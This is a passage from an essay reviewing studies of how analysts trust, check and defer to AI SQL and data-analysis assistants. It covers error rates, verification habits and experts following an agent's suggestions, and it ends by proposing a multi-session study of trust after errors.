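After week six, the analyst may wonder whether she would do better writing queries by hand. Ipeirotis and Zheng compared the two options by giving 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL the same 12 questions from BIRD, the harder of the two benchmarks on which Venkat and Anjali tested GPT-5.1. Half wrote their queries by hand. The other half used a commercial assistant and could edit the queries it wrote. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in spring 2025.

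| | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers per hour (calculated from the rows above) | about 5.4 | about 2.4 |

People with the assistant finished each question 31% faster but produced more than twice as many wrong answers per hour. Their accuracy was 18 points lower, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.08) and shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the system kept timing out. These results give no evidence that people who can read SQL catch enough of an assistant's errors to be more accurate than they would be writing the queries by hand.

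Most of the wrong answers were silent. The assistant rejected any query that would not run, so participants rarely saw a visible failure.

Participants who had the assistant spent much of their time checking whether the SQL matched the question they meant to ask. The experiment can't show how many errors this caught, because it had no group that accepted the queries without reading them. Participants' own sense of progress was not a good guide to accuracy either, since positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer in either group.

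Better tools for checking can help. Ipeirotis and Zheng also describe a 30-person test of SQLucid, a system that links each step of an explanation to the matching part of the query and lets people edit the explanation. Participants completed 85% of the tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two earlier systems. They were also more confident, at 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.3 and 3.8.

A later experiment is more favourable to assistants. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people, half of them beginners, to repair complex queries that ran but did not do what the task required. Each participant was assigned three queries to repair with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and one with only a search engine, with up to 20 minutes for each. Participants ended with a correct query in 23 of 43 attempts with ChatGPT, compared with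 one of 16 with only a search engine.

Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because each person made only one attempt without the assistant. But the gap is large, and the models are newer than the one Ipeirotis and Zheng tested. An analyst who stops using a current assistant because of the older result may therefore be making a mistake, at least if her queries are as hard as the ones in this comparison.

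Participants also did much worse with ChatGPT than the model did alone. They succeeded in 53% of their attempts, while GPT-5.4 reached 90–100% accuracy on the same queries. Eleven attempts ended without an answer, and nine of the 32 finished repairs were wrong. The time limit explains some of these failures, but participants also often gave the model too little information. More than half of their prompts about SQL included neither the task requirements nor a description of the tables, and only five of 60 included everything the model could have used.

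Some participants withheld information from the model on purpose. Several wanted to learn from the task, and one experienced professional did not "want to just completely devolve responsibility". The same person withheld the task requirements because they might influence how the model interpreted the query. That could be a sensible way to get an independent interpretation, since a model given the requirements might be more likely to report that the query meets them.

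Of the 16 participants, 13 checked their repairs by tracing the query clause by clause, and 13 did so by running it. Only five ran parts of a query separately to see intermediate results, and three checked individual rows against the requirements. An analyst who ran the week-six query would see that it runs without errors and returns a believable figure, but would be much more likely to find the double count by looking at the joined rows.

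Delegating more work to an AI agent may make people less able to check it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience in data science used the same agent to complete a test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so they could break the problem down and examine the agent's output.

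The experts' caution might come from having seen such tools fail, or from being able to recognise a bad analysis. The study compared people with different levels of expertise, not the same people before and after an error, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Trust in some tasks and not others

Many of Sullivan and colleagues' participants trusted the assistant more for some tasks than for others. One advanced user relied on it "without doubt" for questions about SQL syntax, after repeatedly seeing it answer them well. Another participant thought it rarely made mistakes with simpler queries, and a third gave it only "manageable tasks". They seem to have kept something like the separate counts that the updating rule recommends for joins and charts.

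An assistant's good record on syntax questions is more trustworthy than a good record on simple queries. A database rejects bad syntax immediately, so the user soon learns whether the answer was right, whereas a simple query can return a wrong total without any warning.

These are the participants' own accounts of how their trust developed. Sullivan and colleagues did not control the assistant's errors or ask for a trust rating after each one, so they observed checking in general. The closest example of a response to a failure was a graduate student who realised that the model "has no idea what the schema looks like" (the schema describes the tables and columns) and wrote prompts differently from then on.

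Trust ratings and acceptance rates would not show this useful response. After week six, the analyst could add a line to her request saying that an order may have several shipments. If the next total is right, she may accept it as readily as before, even though she has learned from the error and changed her request.

People who make charts for a living also use AI for some tasks but not others. For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 visualization practitioners in eight countries in September and October 2025. One used language models to clean data but never for chart ideas, because they kept suggesting "four basic charts". Another avoided using them to generate ideas, explaining, "I don't want it to corrupt my brain."

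The second person would probably avoid using the models however accurate they became. Low use in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that an error put somebody off. The interviews were also about past work, so the researchers did not see anyone respond to an error.

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) reports interviews with 17 scientists about what they would want to verify and keep under human control. Their answers can guide the design of an assistant, but they don't show what people check in practice, since someone who wants to check every result may still skip the check when busy.

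### Following an agent when neither answer is wrong

Analysts also have to make choices that have no right answer, such as whether to count revenue when a customer orders or when the goods ship. An assistant may favour one option. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far experts follow an agent on such choices. Anthropic, which makes the agent tested, published the paper.

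The 50 participants all worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of one thing on another. They spent about an hour using Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for farms in an invented cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand or end it.

They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Another was whether to compare farms by their output levels or by how much their output had changed.

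Participants did not know that a coin flip had decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, adds that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions. Somebody who ignored the agent would have matched the coin flip half the time by chance. If each decision was either one where the participant simply went along with the agent or one where the agent made no difference, the share of the first kind, *d*, follows from

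```
d + (1 − d) / 2 = 0.86
```

which gives 0.72. The agent therefore settled about 72% of the decisions on this simple account, which matches the effect of 72 percentage points that Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated. The agent also had a large effect on whether people switched after they had taken a side. Its direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been chance, but the options it had favoured earlier correctly predicted 82% of those recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

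According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which is a small weakness given the size of the result.

This isn't over-reliance in the usual sense, because no option was wrong. An analyst who sees no strong reason to prefer either measure loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and may save time. The trial also didn't show participants any errors, so the 86% doesn't measure how people behave after seeing one, or how often they would accept a double-counted total.

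The participants' explanations of their choices are more relevant to what happens after an error. When the researchers asked them to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

If analysts remember an assistant's choices as their own, they may not blame the assistant when those choices turn out badly. Suppose the assistant suggests counting revenue by order date, the analyst agrees, and a director later calls the resulting report misleading. The analyst may conclude that she chose poorly and trust the assistant as much as before. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to be careful with interviews in which analysts describe how much they rely on an assistant.

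### Whether a trust rating predicts the next decision

The best evidence that trust predicts later behaviour comes from experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, in which participants answered science questions or diagnosed patients. The researchers compared each trust rating with the person's decision on the next problem. Participants accepted more wrong answers when their trust was high and rejected more correct ones when it was low.

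The researchers matched explanations to each person's trust, and also found that making people pause before answering reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A data-analysis assistant could match its explanations in the same way. It could show the row counts before and after a join to an analyst who has stopped checking, and show one who has stopped believing its totals that they match the ledger.

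Studies of SQL users suggest that trust ratings might predict less about how people use an assistant in ordinary work. In the debugging experiment, participants' median trust rating for ChatGPT's responses was 6 on what appears to be a seven-point scale, but only about a quarter of their prompts asked it to find the error or fix the query. The rest asked for explanations or help with a limited step, and some people who trusted ChatGPT still wanted to do the work themselves.

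Time pressure can have the opposite effect. One participant who worked in industry said she was busy and would probably just paste the query into a language model and let it find the problem. For analysts like her, deadlines may predict behaviour better than trust does.

### Programmers and longer studies

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their session time thinking about and verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. They sometimes kept checking a suggestion after accepting it, so a researcher who counts accepted answers as unchecked would underestimate how much they checked.

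Programmers also tend to leave the details to the tool. In an analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, such as what code to write. If analysts divide the work the same way, they decide to report revenue by region but leave the table joins, where the week-six error arose, to the assistant.

*Looks Fine to Me* is still the closest evidence on what programmers do after an error. It found that they were more alert after a visible failure, but that this faded quickly. It covers one session of work with coding agents, so it can't show whether a serious error at work makes people careful for longer.

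Longer studies seldom control the errors participants see. Anthropic has begun studying how coding agents affect the productivity of quantitative social scientists. It surveyed 1,260 of them in early 2026 and is running an experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. Such a study could follow skilled analysts over time, but what they do after an error is not its stated subject.

### The missing study

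Apparently nobody has yet followed the same analysts through known errors over several sessions. The direct evidence consists of small studies, most of which recorded something else:

| Study | People | What the researchers recorded | Behaviour after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 22 analysts | How people checked AI-written analyses | Only while checking the same answer |
| *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* | 10 biologists | Work on their own data | After visible failures, within one session |
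| Sullivan and colleagues | 16 SQL users | How people repaired and checked queries | Only in some participants' own accounts |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 20 SQL users | Speed, accuracy and spoken remarks | Not measured separately |
| *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* | 20 professionals | Delegation and valid solutions | Not measured separately |
| Spivak and colleagues | 18 visualization practitioners | Interviews about their work | Not observed |
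| Herdağdelen and colleagues | 50 causal-inference practitioners | Choices between defensible options | None, as no option was wrong |

A study to fill the gap could have analysts work with the same assistant in eight weekly sessions and a ninth a month later, requesting ten figures or charts from a realistic company database in each. The researchers would prepare the assistant's answers in advance so they would know which were wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude answers Anthropic's own business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. At that rate, an analyst would see one error every two sessions on average.

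For the third session, analysts would be randomly assigned to three groups. Two groups would get a revenue report with a double count, and the third would get the correct total. Before the fourth session, "finance" would tell only one of the two groups with the double count about the error and its cause.

Comparing the two groups that got the wrong total would show the effect of learning about the error. Comparing the group that was not told about its wrong total with the group that got the correct total would show whether analysts react to an error that nobody confirms. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mostly did not react to such errors.

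The group without the double count would also show how much ratings change over time without an error. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated the same research ideas twice, and the ratings rose by 0.61 points.

The analysts would rate their trust in joins and in charts separately at the start of each session, before seeing a new answer. The researchers would record which answers the analysts accepted, edited or replaced with their own queries, and which silent errors they caught. The analysts could also check any total against a reliable ledger, which would take a few minutes. The researchers would use these checks to measure scrutiny and to see how many answers each analyst had confirmed.

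Two more measurements would make the results easier to judge. Before the third session, the researchers would ask each analyst the two hypothetical questions that Biswas and colleagues used, to work out what response would be proportionate for that analyst. They would also have each analyst write some queries by hand, to tell whether giving up the assistant would be algorithm aversion.

The four possible responses should then leave different traces among the analysts who heard from finance:

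| Response | At the start of session four | In later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated caution | Trust in joins falls by about as much as the rule gives | Trust rises as ledger checks confirm answers |
| Overcorrection | Trust falls much further, or she abandons an assistant that does better than she does | Trust or use stays low despite many confirmed answers |
| Return to overtrust | Trust falls and checking increases | Trust rises without confirmed answers, and she misses more silent errors |
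| No change | Trust and checking match those of the uninformed group | They continue to match |

The session after a month's break would test whether people forget the double count, particularly if the researchers reminded half of the informed group about it.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose 30% of the uninformed analysts and 50% of the informed ones compare the revenue total with the ledger in session four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 93 people in each of the three groups, or roughly 280 in all. If a fifth drop out, they would have to recruit 350. With ten people in each group, as in the comparison by Ipeirotis and Zheng, they would have the same chance only if the difference were between 30% and nearly 90%.

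At an hour per session, the study would also take 280 analysts a combined 2,500 hours or so, which may be one reason nobody has run it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for experiments like this one, in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

A company could run a cheaper version with its own analysts. It would recheck a random sample of the assistant's answers, correct any errors and tell each analyst the result. For similar requests, which analysts get a wrong answer is largely a matter of luck, so the company could compare how analysts work after learning that an answer was right or wrong. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 rechecked answers would include about 50 errors. The company wouldn't have to plant wrong figures in real reports, but analysts might check less themselves if they know somebody is rechecking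 the answers.
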